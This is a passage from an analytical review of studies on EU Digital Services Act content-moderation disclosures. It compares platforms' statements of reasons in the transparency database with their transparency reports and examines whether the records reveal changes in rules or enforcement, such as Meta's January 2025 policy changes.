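The software then ranked the 124 passages by how well each matched TikTok's explanation. One method, BM25, compares the words that two texts share and gives more weight to rare ones. Another uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. The best results came from combining the two:

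combined score = α × keyword score + (1 − α) × embedding score

With α set to 0.2, the combination ranked the assistants' chosen passage first for 71% of the statements and in the top five for 89%. The best embedding model alone ranked it first for 56%, and BM25 alone for 58%. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, had to name a single passage and was right 40% of the time. Esser and Spanakis tried several values of α on the same statements, so the 71% is probably slightly too high.

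A user could reasonably use such a tool to find the rule TikTok probably meant, but a regulator could not use it to establish which rule TikTok applied. The software looks for the passage whose wording best matches the explanation, and the researchers scored it against choices on which legally trained readers often disagreed. They did not check its results against TikTok's own record of the clause, if it keeps one.

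### Ten questions for 25 statements

The newest close reading, *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026), covers far fewer statements but many more platforms. It lists ten questions that readers should be able to answer from a record so that they can understand a decision, know its limits, repeat it and challenge it. The questions include what material the platform considered, which rule it applied and how, why the case was open to doubt, and where someone could contest the outcome.

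Brandes first checked which of the questions the form's 35 fields cover. They fully cover four: what material the platform relied on, who decided, under which rule, and with what result. They partly cover two more. The form has no field for why the case was in doubt, what the restriction depends on, whether anyone could repeat the decision, or how to challenge it.

Brandes then put the 396 platforms in the database's filter into a random order and took the first statement listed for each on 2 November 2026, skipping platforms with none, until there were 25 statements. Two of the 25 came from later in the month because of database errors. A language model graded the statements and Brandes checked its grades. Eighteen of the 25 had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule. Fifteen of these only repeated the ground or category, described the process or named no rule. The other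 three named a narrower rule but did not identify what in the item brought it under that rule.

On a stricter reading, the number of statements that fail rises from 18 to 24. The six additional statements gave short reasons, such as "Photo Quality Issue" for a rejected photograph. Whether this counts as an explanation is debatable, because the seller learns what kind of fault to look for but not whether the picture was blurred, too dark or too small. Only one statement passed both readings. It concerned a browser extension that the platform had removed for requesting two named permissions that the extension did not use.

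Some entries were plainly wrong or empty. One platform wrote "VIDE", French for "empty", in the mandatory field for the facts. Another admitted that it did not know when the user had posted the content. It had entered the date of the decision instead so that the database would accept the statement. A third described a closed account as suspended, and cited a report of a violation but listed its own initiative as the source.

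The sample gives a small news site the same weight as Reddit, so it describes practices across platforms rather than the typical statement in the database, where a few companies submit most of the statements. With only 25 platforms in the sample, the true share of platforms that would fail the more lenient reading could plausibly be anywhere from half to almost nine in ten. The grades also depend on one language model and one reader. Even so, the sample shows that three years after the database opened, generic text was common well beyond the large networks that dominated the early studies.

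### Changing the form

Groesch and colleagues argue that the database's design itself prevents it from meeting its aims. They ran exploratory statistical models on 3.52 billion statements from major social networks over 20 months, mainly to see which questions the records could answer. They found that the records lack key information for checking decisions and tracking illegal content, and they raise concerns about the reliability of what platforms enter. They also criticise the database as hard to use. Its search page, run by the European Commission, displays only the first 10,000 results and lets users export 1,000 of them by hand, so larger studies need the daily files or a special interface for researchers.

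Ranucci and colleagues write that the prevailing view in the literature is that platforms formally comply without providing substantive insight, citing *In search of reason*, a 2025 working paper by Klafkowska-Waśniowska and Drag. They also report that Groesch and colleagues found that nearly half of the platforms studied supplied no meaningful information beyond the mandatory category.

Most proposed remedies would add mandatory fields. Trujillo and colleagues want to make keywords mandatory. They also want separate records of what caused a decision and what it restricted, so that a platform could report suspending an account because of one video. Ranucci and colleagues propose a field for the kind of rule, such as harm, trade or eligibility, with extra values for each type of service. Online shops could then report more precisely while still using the categories they share with social networks.

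These changes would reduce the ambiguity caused by the form, but "VIDE" was entered in a field that was already mandatory, and YouTube's "other" would have satisfied a rule requiring a keyword in every statement. Article 17 already requires explanations to be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible", but Ranucci and colleagues note that it provides no benchmark, so platforms decide how much detail is enough.

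Users may receive fuller explanations than the public copies contain, but GFF, a German civil liberties organisation, alleges otherwise in a complaint against TikTok. It says users often cannot tell why a post broke the rules or why they lost an account, and that requests for more detail frequently bring no better answer or a very late one. Testing this more widely would require copies of the notices users received.

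## Comparing a platform's disclosures with one another

A platform that restricts a post discloses the decision publicly in a statement of reasons and again as part of a total in its transparency report, and the two should agree. If a company's report lists four million removals and the database holds 150,000 statements for the same months, at least one figure is wrong or the two count different things. Anyone can look for such mismatches because both sources are public and the comparison does not require access to the content.

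Comparing a platform's disclosures with one another was slow before the common template. When the first reports using the template were due, the European Commission said in *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026) that the shared categories were "enabling consistency checks across the two DSA transparency tools at scale".

### Three kinds of check

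*From Reports to Reality* (Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn, 2025) takes the idea of comparing disclosures from financial auditing, where contradictory accounts are a reason to look more closely. An internal check compares figures within one report, for instance by adding up the rows of a table. An external check compares two kinds of disclosure about the same period, and a historical check compares one period's report with the next. The paper applies all three checks to Instagram's first four reports.

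In its first report, Instagram counted 76.3 million removed items, but the named categories added up to only 4.9 million. Instagram labelled the total as including "other violations", which accounted for the gap, but readers could not tell why it had removed that 94% of the material. The second report added a row for spam, with 29.6 million removals, and the unexplained remainder fell to 1.4 million, so most of the earlier remainder was probably spam. By the fourth report, the remainder was about 0.1 million.

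Comparing a platform's own figures also reveals obvious errors. Trujillo and colleagues found in their 2026 study that X's report for the second half of 2025 listed more English-language moderators than total moderators. Google reported 47 million monthly YouTube users in the Netherlands, 1.65 times the country's residents, businesses and monthly foreign visitors combined. In the same report, Google wrote that a country's users should generally not exceed its residents plus its active businesses.

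Comparisons over time are harder to interpret. Instagram reported removing six times as many items for child nudity and physical abuse in its third report as in its second, while the number removed automatically fell by a quarter. Meta did not explain either change. It also reported 5,400 reviewers who work in no particular language, then 2,500, then 4,600. These may be real changes, but companies also add, merge and split categories between reports. According to *TikTok*, a trade-press article from Global Dating Insights, TikTok first counted comments in its report on the second half of 2025, so its total of about 112 million removed items is not comparable with earlier totals.

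### Instagram's account terminations

For their main external check, Sekwenz and colleagues compared the number of accounts that Instagram reported terminating with the number in the database.

| Instagram report | Terminations in the report | Terminations in the database | Database compared with report |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (to September 2023) | 9.5 million | 0.1 million | Not comparable |
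| Second (October 2023 to March 2024) | 15.4 million | 9.0 million | 41% fewer |
| Third (April to September 2024) | 18.0 million | 12.6 million | 30% fewer |
| Fourth | 18.5 million | 23.7 million | 28% more |

The first row is not a useful comparison, because Instagram began filing statements only a few days before that report's period ended. In the other rows, the gap changes direction. If the only difference were that the database used a broader or narrower definition of termination than the reports, its count would be consistently higher or lower. Something must have changed between the third report and the fourth, either in what Instagram counted or in when it filed. Late filing could have moved some terminations from one period into the next, and over the last three periods combined the database's count is only 13% lower than the reports'.

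Differences in wording may also contribute to the mismatch. Instagram's reports refer to terminated accounts, while its statements often refer to restricted ones, which could include temporary suspensions. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Instagram* (2025) also warns that, because of "process and/or product limitations", Meta could not always separate Instagram's data from that of its other services. Sekwenz and colleagues found an example in the earlier reports, where one figure for removed business content covered both Instagram and Facebook.

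### The first comparison, in 2023

Trujillo and colleagues made the first systematic comparison of the two sources in their earlier paper. They copied figures by hand from the eight social networks' autumn 2023 reports and compared them with the first 100 days of statements.

X had the most contradictions. It reported that software had taken 74.3% of its two million actions against accounts and 36.5% of its 56,000 actions against content, but it marked none of its statements as automated. Papaevangelou and Votta note that other research teams found the same contradiction. The totals did not match either. X reported 2.05 million actions in 54 days but filed only 466,400 statements in 100 days.

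The exemption for bulk commercial spam may explain much of this. X reported that 1.89 million of the account actions were against spam and platform manipulation, and many of these may not have required a statement. They could include all 1.5 million automated account actions. But the exemption is a poor explanation for the roughly 20,000 automated actions against content, because about 70% of X's content actions concerned violent speech, abuse or harassment.

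TikTok reported that 45% of the content it removed, not counting adverts, was removed automatically, but the share in its statements was 95%. Its report covered only September 2023, so the periods barely overlap. The report also apparently left out comments, while more than half of TikTok's statements concerned text. Leaving out comments cannot explain the whole difference, because TikTok marked 92% of all its statements as fully automated. Even if every statement about text was fully automated, more than 80% of the others must have been too.

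Meta reported that software had removed 94% of the offending content on Facebook and 98% on Instagram, yet it marked no statement from either service as fully automated. Its report and statements are consistent only if partially and fully automated decisions are counted together. LinkedIn's difference was smaller, 99% in its report against 85% in its statements, and could reflect a real change between the periods they cover. Pinterest's disclosures were the most consistent, and its report divided decisions into manual, hybrid and automated ones, much as the database does.

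Snapchat credited a few hundred statements to trusted flaggers before any regulator had appointed one. The mismatch probably arose because Snapchat ran its own programme with the same name.

### The first test under the common template

Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci repeated the comparison in 2026 with far better data. They compared all 630.27 million statements that the eight networks filed in the second half of 2025 with the machine-readable tables in the companies' reports for the same six months. Their main comparison covers actions the platforms took on their own initiative against content or accounts that broke their terms. These actions make up nearly all statements on most of the platforms.

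They measured each gap with a logarithm:

log ratio = ln(actions in the report ÷ statements in the database)

A value of zero means that the two counts are equal, and a positive value means that the report's is higher. For LinkedIn the calculation is ln(4.01 million ÷ 0.15 million), or ln(26.7), which is about 3.29. The published value is 3.299, because the researchers used unrounded counts, and it corresponds to a ratio of about 27. The logarithm treats both directions alike: a report with twice as many actions as the database scores +0.69, and one with half as many scores −0.69. (Trujillo and colleagues call the measure log-odds, but their values are logarithms of this simple ratio.)

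| Platform | Statements in the database | Actions in the report | Log ratio | Report ÷ database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million | −0.068 | 0.93 |
| Instagram | 53.09 million | 55.92 million | +0.052 | 1.05 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million | +3.299 | 27 |
| Pinterest | 168.57 million | 184.34 million | +0.089 | 1.09 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million | +3.357 | 29 |
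| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million | +0.425 | 1.5 |
| X | None | 20.87 million | – | – |
| YouTube, user content | 0.17 million | 29.95 million | +5.186 | About 180 |
| YouTube, adverts | 48.98 million | 48.25 million | −0.015 | 0.99 |

The number of actions in the transparency reports matches the number in the database to within 10% for Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest and YouTube's adverts. LinkedIn, Snapchat and YouTube's user content have the most extreme ratios between the two counts, but a platform with a less extreme ratio can have a larger absolute gap. TikTok reported 90 million more actions than it filed statements for, which is more than the gaps for LinkedIn, Snapchat, X and YouTube's user content combined. Across all eight companies, the reports list about 794 million actions and the database about 625 million.

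Most of the actions in the companies' reports have no statement under any label. Mislabelling, such as recording an own-initiative action as a response to a notice, therefore cannot be the main reason the reports list more actions than the table. LinkedIn filed only 0.18 million statements of any kind, Snapchat filed 2.45 million, and YouTube filed 2.9 million apart from its own-initiative actions on adverts. Even if all of these belonged in the table, the reports would still list 22, 8 and 10 times as many actions.

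X's two disclosures do not overlap. X wrote in its report that illegality is never its reason for taking measures on its own initiative, and it listed 20.87 million such measures for breaches of its terms. All its statements in the database cite illegal content and follow notices of an unspecified kind.

Other companies also had trouble separating illegal content from breaches of their terms. LinkedIn and Pinterest explained that when content breaks both the law and their terms, they report it as a breach of their terms. TikTok stated that it bases all its own-initiative actions on its terms, yet it filed more than a hundred statements that cited illegality. Snapchat was still the only company that regularly used the field for content that breaks both, in 28.9% of cases.

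The researchers also rated each company on the timeliness of its statements, the formatting of its report, and the consistency and completeness of both. No company did well on every count. Many of the formatting faults were trivial, such as the wrong country code for Greece. Others defeated the purpose of the template. YouTube, for example, linked to a PDF where its user numbers should have been.

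### Notices and trusted flaggers

Actions that follow a notice should be easier to trace, because each starts with a message from outside the platform. The table below gives the number of these actions in each source and separates notices sent by trusted flaggers from those that anyone else may send under Article 16 of the Act.

| Platform | Other notices: database | Other notices: report | Trusted flaggers: database | Trusted flaggers: report |
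|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 186,213 | 155,213 | 809 | 1,116 |
| Instagram | 81,599 | 89,275 | 208 | 476 |
| LinkedIn | 24,570 | 484 | None | None |
| Pinterest | 335 | 1,362 | None | 362 |
| Snapchat | 1,755,538 | 2,961 | 390 | 407 |
| TikTok | 59,412 | 95,993 | 163 | 120 |
| X | None | 388,095 | None | 922 |
| YouTube | 210,933 | 418,761 | 1 | 84 |

Snapchat's figure for notices is almost 600 times higher in the database than in its report, while its figure for own-initiative actions is higher in the report. The reason may be that the European Commission's template counts an action as own-initiative unless it follows an official order or an Article 16 notice. If a user complains through another channel that a video breaks Snapchat's rules, and Snapchat removes it, the report counts the removal as own-initiative. If Snapchat's filing software labels all user complaints as Article 16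 notices, the database counts the same removal under notices. This explanation is a guess, but it would also fit LinkedIn's figures, which show the same pattern on a smaller scale.

The figures for trusted flagger notices are much smaller. The eight companies reported 3,487 actions after these notices, and the database contains 1,571. Platforms must give the notices priority, so one would expect careful records, but YouTube reported 84 actions and filed one statement. These numbers are small enough that a platform or a regulator could check each case and find out what happened to the other 83.

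### How much of the work software did

Trujillo and colleagues also compared the share of own-initiative actions that the companies attributed to software in their reports and in their statements. They measured the difference with Cohen's h, which is 0 when two percentages are equal and about 3.14 when one is 0% and the other 100%. Facebook, TikTok and Snapchat gave similar shares in both sources. Pinterest, LinkedIn and YouTube reported far more automation in their reports than in their statements. For YouTube's adverts, h was 1.5, which could mean 100% in one source and 54% in the other. The two sources' counts of those advert decisions differ by less than 2%, so the automation shares can differ widely even when the totals nearly match.

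The results depend on how the researchers classified the entries. The template covers measures taken solely by automated means, but the researchers also counted partially automated decisions in the database as automated. If they hadn't, Facebook's disclosures would contradict each other instead of matching closely, because Meta again marked no statement as fully automated.

Pinterest marked 99% of its statements as partially automated decisions, so under this rule its share in the database should be close to 100%, like the very high share in its report. But the researchers found a wider gap for Pinterest than for any other platform. They may have counted a statement as automated only if detection was automated too, and Pinterest almost never reports automated detection. If so, whether Pinterest's disclosures conflict depends on which of the two automation fields one uses.

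The template's ambiguous column may have affected LinkedIn's and YouTube's figures. Its heading refers to detection, but its instruction refers to measures. In 2023, both companies most often reported that software had found the content and a person had decided what to do. A company following the heading could enter such a case as automated in its report, but as a human decision in the database. Both entries would be defensible, but they would create a large gap between the report and the database.

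### Missing and late statements

The Act does not define "without undue delay" in days, and platforms' filing patterns differ widely. LinkedIn, Snapchat and YouTube filed statements every day in the second half of 2025, typically within a day of the decision. Facebook and Instagram missed the same two days at the end of July. Pinterest filed nothing for 16 days in early October, then caught up in about nine days, but its median delay for the half-year was still close to zero.

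X filed nothing on 52 days, 28% of the period. All of them fell in the first eight weeks, and X filed only a handful of statements on the other four days, so anyone using the database to follow moderation then would have seen almost nothing from it. X then filed the backlog over about three months, and its median communication delay for the half-year was 30.9 days. TikTok filed nothing on 36 days and had a median delay of 17.6 days.

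Both companies filed faster in 2023. X started a week late but soon caught up and then filed on the day of each decision, according to Trujillo and colleagues' earlier paper. TikTok also began with same-day filing, but its average delay rose to as much as eight days within the first 100 days.

Late filing can distort comparisons, because a decision made in December may not reach the database until January. TikTok filed about 0.9 million statements a day, so a delay of 17.6 days would push roughly 16 million of them past the end of the half-year. That is less than a fifth of its gap of 90 million, and late statements from the previous half-year would offset some of the 16 million.

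### Why the figures differ

Trujillo and colleagues stress that public data cannot show what causes these gaps or which source is more accurate. Some explanations still fit the data better than others.

X's report was detailed and mostly coherent, while its statements repeated the implausible entries of 2023. The researchers suspect that different teams produce the two, which would explain the discrepancy. Facebook and Instagram, by contrast, share their guidelines, staff and systems, and their entries were nearly identical, with the same two days missing. Separate teams can explain why a contradiction goes unnoticed, but at least one of the contradictory figures must still be wrong or incomplete.

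Different counting rules probably matter more than the published comparisons allow for. Trujillo and colleagues write that reports and statements should in principle give the same count of own-initiative actions, but bulk commercial spam needs no statement and can still be counted in a report. This effect may be large, judging by Instagram's older figures. Its second, third and fourth reports list 38 million spam removals. For the same periods, Sekwenz and colleagues counted just over 58 million Instagram statements, of which 45 million recorded terminated accounts. That leaves about 13 million statements for everything else, too few for Instagram to have filed one for each spam removal.

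The same exemption could cover much of what is missing for LinkedIn, Snapchat, X and YouTube. The reports don't show whether it does, because their template has no standard category for spam, although a company may add its own sub-category. LinkedIn would have broken no rule if its 3.9 million missing actions were all exempt spam, but it should have published records of them if they were removals of harassment or fake job adverts.

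Much of the disagreement about automation comes from unclear definitions. Ranucci and colleagues similarly suspect that the design of the database's categories encourages vague labels. HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, analysed seven platforms' 2024 reports and predicted that the common template would fix only some of the reports' faults and might create new ones. The template's ambiguous column on automation is an example of a new fault.

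A few of the gaps are certainly ordinary errors, such as X's surplus of English-speaking moderators. Deliberate concealment does not explain most of the gaps well, because the companies themselves published the larger figures. Concealment would be more plausible where the figures in both sources are too low, but comparing the sources cannot detect that.

### Why agreement would not be proof

A platform's statements and its report can agree and both be wrong, because the platform produces both. Suppose its software hides 10,000 posts from other users' feeds, and the company does not treat this as a restriction. The company would then file no statements about those posts and leave them out of its report.

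Sekwenz and colleagues write that Meta, in its assessment of Instagram's risks, describes demoting "borderline" posts, which come close to breaking a rule without doing so. They could not trace this practice in the figures on moderation, which may therefore leave it out.

Agreement is also weak evidence when both figures have the same origin. If a company compiled its report from the statements it had already filed, the two would always match, but any omission or false entry in the statements would carry over to the report. A match between two separate systems is better evidence, but separate systems are also more likely to produce mismatches. Facebook's close match may therefore reflect how Meta compiles its figures more than whether they are complete.

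### Automating the checks

*Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (Tessa, Amram and colleagues, 2025) proposes two automatic procedures. The first extracts each total from a transparency report, recalculates it from the statements in the database and flags any difference. For example, if a company reported how many comments it removed as hate speech, the software would count the statements with the same dates, content type and category. At the time, this meant extracting numbers from PDFs with text recognition or language models, but the common template has since made most of that extraction unnecessary. The paper says this procedure tests whether the disclosures are coherent, not whether they are true.

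The second procedure uses the platform's own data, requested under Article 40. Software would collect everything the platform moderated in a given period, classify it by type of violation, reconstruct the statement that each decision should have produced and compare that statement with the one in the database. This could expose a decision that the company left out of both public sources, if the data it handed over included that decision. The procedure would also make mistakes. For example, if the classifier labeled satire as hate speech, a correct statement would be flagged as false. Tessa and colleagues describe the method but have not run it on a platform's data.

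Trujillo and colleagues want every report to pass an automatic test before publication. The test would catch wrong country codes, percentages on the wrong scale and missing values, and a simple rule about totals would have caught X's extra moderators. It would miss LinkedIn's gap, which isn't visible in its report alone, unless the software also queried the database. They also suggest registering a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents. The European Commission runs the database and wrote the template, so it is well placed to compare the two sources for every platform at each deadline. Sekwenz and colleagues would require independent auditors to reconcile the sources, and platforms to treat mismatches as a risk in their own assessments.

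Software can only compare fields that mean the same thing in both disclosures, which is one reason for the explicit definitions that Trujillo and colleagues want. Without an agreed meaning for "solely automated", an automatic check could flag Pinterest every six months and nobody would know whether it had done anything wrong. Trujillo and colleagues would also let companies add tables where the template does not fit, as YouTube did for its adverts.

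## Records over time: can they show that rules or enforcement changed?

When a platform changes its rules or software, its records should in principle show the effects. If it relaxes its rule on insults in January, for example, it may remove fewer insults in February. But removals also rise and fall for other reasons, and the public records rarely contain enough information to identify the cause.

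### Four causes of the same fall

The number of posts that a platform removes in a given period depends on three quantities:

removals = rule-breaking posts × recall + wrongful removals

Whether a post breaks a rule depends on the version in force at the time, so editing the rule can change how many posts break it even if users keep posting the same things.

Suppose users post 10,000 insults a month that break a platform's rule. The platform removes 80% of them and also removes 1,000 harmless posts by mistake, so it reports 9,000 removals. The next month it reports 5,000. Any of the four changes in the table could have caused the drop.

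| What changed | Rule-breaking posts | Recall | Wrongful removals | Reported removals | Rule-breaking posts left up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (first month) | 10,000 | 80% | 1,000 | 9,000 | 2,000 |
| Narrower rule | 5,000 | 80% | 1,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Weaker classifier | 10,000 | 40% | 1,000 | 5,000 | 6,000 |
| Better-behaved users | 5,000 | 80% | 1,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Different counting | 10,000 | 80% | 1,000 | 5,000, with 4,000 moved to another category | 2,000 |

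The last column would reveal the weaker classifier. Some companies publish an estimate of this kind, called prevalence, of how much of what users see breaks the rules. But prevalence cannot distinguish a narrower rule from better-behaved users, because the rows for those two cases are identical. Somebody would have to apply the old rule to the new posts to tell them apart.

A rule can also change without affecting the count. If the platform narrows its rule but doesn't update its software, the software will keep removing the 4,000 posts that the new rule allows. Those removals are now wrongful, but the platform still reports 9,000 removals.

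### The 2024 European elections

The European Parliament elections of 6 to 9 June 2024 gave researchers a fixed point for checking whether moderation changed. In their risk assessments, platforms had described special measures for the elections, such as dedicated teams and closer monitoring. *When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) looked for traces of these measures in 1.58 billion statements of reasons from the eight large social networks, covering 1 March to 31 October 2024.

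They divided the eight months into three phases: up to 5 June, from 10 June to 17 July, and from 19 July to the end of October. The new Parliament elected the president of the Commission on 18 July, the day between the last two phases. The researchers left out the voting days to avoid distortions.

For each platform, they counted the statements per day and calculated the average delay between posting and moderation. They then split each series into a trend, a repeating cycle and leftover noise, and measured the slope of the trend in each phase. They also measured how clearly the trend stood out:

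trend strength = 1 − variance of the noise ÷ variance of the trend and noise together

A value near 1 means a steady trend, and a value near 0 means that daily noise drowns it out.

The number of statements rose more steeply in the second phase on six of the eight platforms, most of all on Facebook, but not on LinkedIn or YouTube. Delays shortened on Facebook and lengthened on Pinterest. The researchers judged these changes modest and found no meaningful sign that platforms had adapted to the elections. *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (Shahi, Tessa and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study with fewer tests, reached the same conclusion.

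The later paper adds a search for change points, dates when the behaviour of a series shifts. The most common were 29 June, on five platforms, and 19 July, on three. Tessa and colleagues noted that 29 June coincided with new EU sanctions on Belarus and 19 July with a worldwide computer outage. These links are weak because some news event falls near almost any date. For example, 19 July was also the day after the vote for Commission president.

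Moderation delays grew on several platforms from late August, so the researchers also checked whether platforms had moderated election posts after the election. They compared posting and moderation dates and found no cluster of late decisions about posts from the election period.

Finally, they examined the eight most prominent spikes and compared each with the two weeks on either side. Only one was clearly linked to the elections. On 11 September, LinkedIn restricted many comments as election misinformation, about 45 days after users had posted them, and people made almost all the decisions. LinkedIn was one of two networks that had played down politics in their risk assessments, saying their users did not come for it.

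The researchers could recognise this spike only because LinkedIn had chosen a specific category. For most of the other spikes, the statements were too vague to show whether there was a connection. TikTok's spike on 10 May came from a mass suspension of accounts, for which TikTok gave only generic reasons. That day it also filed more than 12,000 statements in which the moderation date came before the posting date.

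Tessa and colleagues offer two explanations for the overall result. Platforms may not have changed their moderation, either because they thought their existing practices were enough or because they chose not to. This would contradict their risk assessments, and outside observers did document election disinformation on the major platforms. Alternatively, platforms may have changed their moderation in ways the database did not show. They may have left decisions out, the categories may be too broad, and some preventive measures produce no statements. The researchers add that there may have been little election content to remove.

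The second reading is at least as plausible as the first, because even a large change in election moderation would be hard to see in daily totals. Facebook filed about 1.1 million statements a day in this period. If it normally restricted 2,000 election posts a day and then doubled that number, its daily total would rise by about 0.2%. Filtering by category would help only if platforms used the categories precisely, but in the last 100 days of the study they put an average of 41% of their statements in the vague "scope of platform service" category, compared with 43% in the database's first 100 days.

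Even the basic counts are uncertain. The paper's figures for the eight platforms add up to 1.33 billion statements, not 1.58 billion. It reports 300.8 million from Instagram in eight months, but Sekwenz and colleagues, using the same database, counted just over 58 million for a longer period that includes those months. That difference is far larger than any effect of the elections would be.

### Instagram's shrinking totals

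Transparency reports give totals by type of violation, which should make changes easier to follow. Across Instagram's first four reports under the Act, the total number of removed items fell by 91%, from 76.3 million to 6.8 million. Sekwenz and colleagues calculated that the total fell by 51%, 67% and 44% between successive reports, and noted that Meta explained none of these falls. Meta's *Transparency Report for Instagram* (2025), the fifth in the series, gave a total of 14.3 million.

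| Report | Period | Items removed | Of which spam | Other removals per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | To September 2023 | 76.3 million | Not listed | – |
| Second | October 2023 to March 2024 | 37.0 million | 29.6 million | 1.24 million |
| Third | April to September 2024 | 12.1 million | 5.2 million | 1.16 million |
| Fourth | Probably October to December 2024 | 6.8 million | 3.2 million | 1.17 million |
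| Fifth | January to June 2025 | 14.3 million | 6.8 million | 1.25 million |

The fall in Instagram's removals from the third report to the fourth probably reflects a shorter reporting period rather than a real decline. The third report covered April to September 2024, according to the trade news site PPC Land, and the fifth began on 1 January 2025, which leaves only three months for the fourth. Notices about illegal content also halved in the fourth report, from 322,000 to 164,000, before rising to 415,000 in the fifth, which supports this explanation. Instagram's monthly removals rose slightly over the three reports, from 2.0 million to 2.3 million and then 2.4 million.

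The larger fall from the second report to the third was real, but it was almost entirely in spam. Excluding spam, Instagram's removals stayed at about 1.2 million items a month from October 2023 to June 2025. The first report can't be included in this comparison because it has no row for spam.

Spam removals may have fallen because spammers posted less, because the software caught less, or because Meta stopped more spam before it appeared. For instance, if Meta closes a spammer's account early, there are no posts to remove. Instagram did close more accounts, but the timing doesn't fit this last explanation well. Monthly closures rose only from 2.6 million to 3.0 million between the second and third reports, when spam removals fell most. In the fourth report, monthly closures doubled to 6.2 million, while monthly spam removals rose slightly.

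Changes to the categories create other false trends. The third report listed drugs and firearms separately, with a combined total of about 7,400 removals a month. The fourth replaced them with a single category for restricted goods and services, with about 49,000 a month, and the fifth reported about 45,000. Because the figure jumped when the category changed and then stayed near its new level, the broader category is a more likely explanation than a sudden crackdown on drug and firearm posts.

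The fourth report also merged terrorism and hate organisations into one row and added rows for fraud, cybersecurity and intellectual property. Instagram may already have been removing such material under "other violations", so the new fraud row does not show that it had only just started to act against fraud.

TikTok's figures can mislead in a similar way. It removed about 21.2 million items in the EU in the second half of 2024, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok’s latest EU report reveals content removals and user growth*. A year later the figure was about 112 million, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. The later total includes the newly counted comments and breaches of TikTok's advertising and shop rules. TikTok's filings in the database fell from about 2.6 million statements a day in March to October 2024 to 0.9 million a day in the second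 half of 2025. Its moderation therefore appears to have grown fivefold when measured by remov totals, but to have shrunk by almost two-thirds when measured by database filings.

### Meta's rule changes of January 2025

On 7 January 2025, Meta announced that it would relax several of its rules, rely less on automated detection and end its fact-checking programme in the United States. The date and the new wording of the rules are public, so this is a good test of whether the records can show that they changed.

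Meta rewrote its hate speech rule and renamed it "hateful conduct." Schneider's *Meta removes many hate speech protections* (2025) notes that the new version explicitly permits allegations of mental illness based on gender or sexual orientation and no longer mentions offline violence. It also allows users to compare women to household objects and to call for gay people to be excluded from certain professions, according to Axios' *Meta's new policies open gate to hate* (2025).

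Meta separately changed its software to rely more on users' reports for less serious violations, while still searching proactively for illegal content and severe violations. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) also describes switching off systems that made too many mistakes and requiring more confidence before removing content. The new wording of the rules reduced the number of posts that broke them, while the stricter thresholds should have reduced both recall and wrongful removals. Meta therefore changed all three quantities in the formula at about the same time.

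Not all of Meta's changes applied in Europe. *Meta's new content policies may impress Trump, European regulators not so much* (Brandstätter, Hersey and Figueiredo, 2025) describes the moderation changes as global and the fact-checking redesign as specific to the United States. The campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate concluded in *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025) that the new hate speech policy applied worldwide at once, but that other major changes affected only American users at first. Instagram's fifth EU report is consistent with fact-checking having continued in Europe, because it lists about 68,000 posts that Instagram showed to fewer people after fact-checks.

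The table below shows how many items Instagram removed per month in the EU before and after the announcement, assuming the fourth report covers three months.

| Type of violation | April to September 2024 | October to December 2024 | January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, later hateful conduct | 242,000 (92% automated) | 239,000 (89%) | 241,000 (89%) |
| Bullying and harassment | 196,000 (86%) | 160,000 (69%) | 142,000 (59%) |
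| Violence and incitement | 172,000 (92%) | 185,000 (80%) | 133,000 (61%) |

Adjusted for the length of the reporting periods, removals for hateful conduct hardly changed after Meta relaxed its rule. The unadjusted totals doubled. INACH's *Overview of the latest transparency reports under the DSA*, published by a network of groups that monitor online hate, gives 716,246 removals for the fourth report, and the fifth report gives 1,443,511. Demotions for hateful conduct, which make posts less visible without removing them, were also steady at about 18,000 a month.

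The number of removals could have stayed flat for several reasons. The statements that Meta now permits may have made up only a small part of its removals in Europe. The software may have kept removing posts that the new rule allows. Hateful posts may also have become more common, so that a narrower rule still produced as many removals. Outsiders cannot tell which of these happened without seeing the posts.

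The figures for violence and incitement look more like an effect of the announcement. Automated removals fell from 148,000 to 80,000 a month while non-automated removals rose from 38,000 to 52,000, as one would expect if Meta relied less on automated detection in Europe too. But automated removals for bullying had already fallen from 169,000 to 110,000 a month in late 2024, so at least some of the shift away from automation began before the announcement.

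The database's daily records would show more precisely when these changes began. But their usefulness depends on whether Instagram labels hateful posts as hateful, and Tessa and colleagues found that Instagram's use of the vaguest category had grown by the autumn of 2024. The categories also changed in July 2025, which limits comparisons over longer periods.

Meta's own figures, which cover its platforms more broadly, show that in early 2025 it took action against less content in a range of policy areas, and that users reported a larger share of that content before Meta acted. Meta estimated that 10% to 20% of its removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, and said it had halved mistakes in the United States by the end of March. Halving mistakes would lower removals by 5% to 10%, so any larger fall must have come from fewer correct removals. Correct removals could have fallen because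 the software caught less or because fewer posts broke the new rules.

Meta also reported that prevalence stayed about the same for most types of violation, which suggests that fewer removals did little harm, but this is weak evidence for hateful conduct. If Meta measures prevalence against its current rules, posts that the new rule permits no longer count. The narrower rule should then have lowered prevalence even if users saw the same posts, so prevalence could have stayed flat while users saw more material that the old rule prohibited.

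Other prevalence figures have moved because Meta changed how it measures them. On Facebook, the figure for violent and graphic content rose from 0.06% to 0.07% at the end of 2024 to about 0.09% in early 2025. It later reached 0.19% to 0.20%, then fell to 0.15% to 0.16% at the end of 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes the third-quarter increase largely to better training for the reviewers who label the samples. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the later fall to adjusted detection software.

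Some changes are accidental. Meta reported that a bug had reduced its removals of organised hate on Facebook in early 2025, and that another bug briefly more than doubled wrongful removals late that year. If Meta had not disclosed the first bug, an outsider could easily have attributed the fall in removals to the January announcement.

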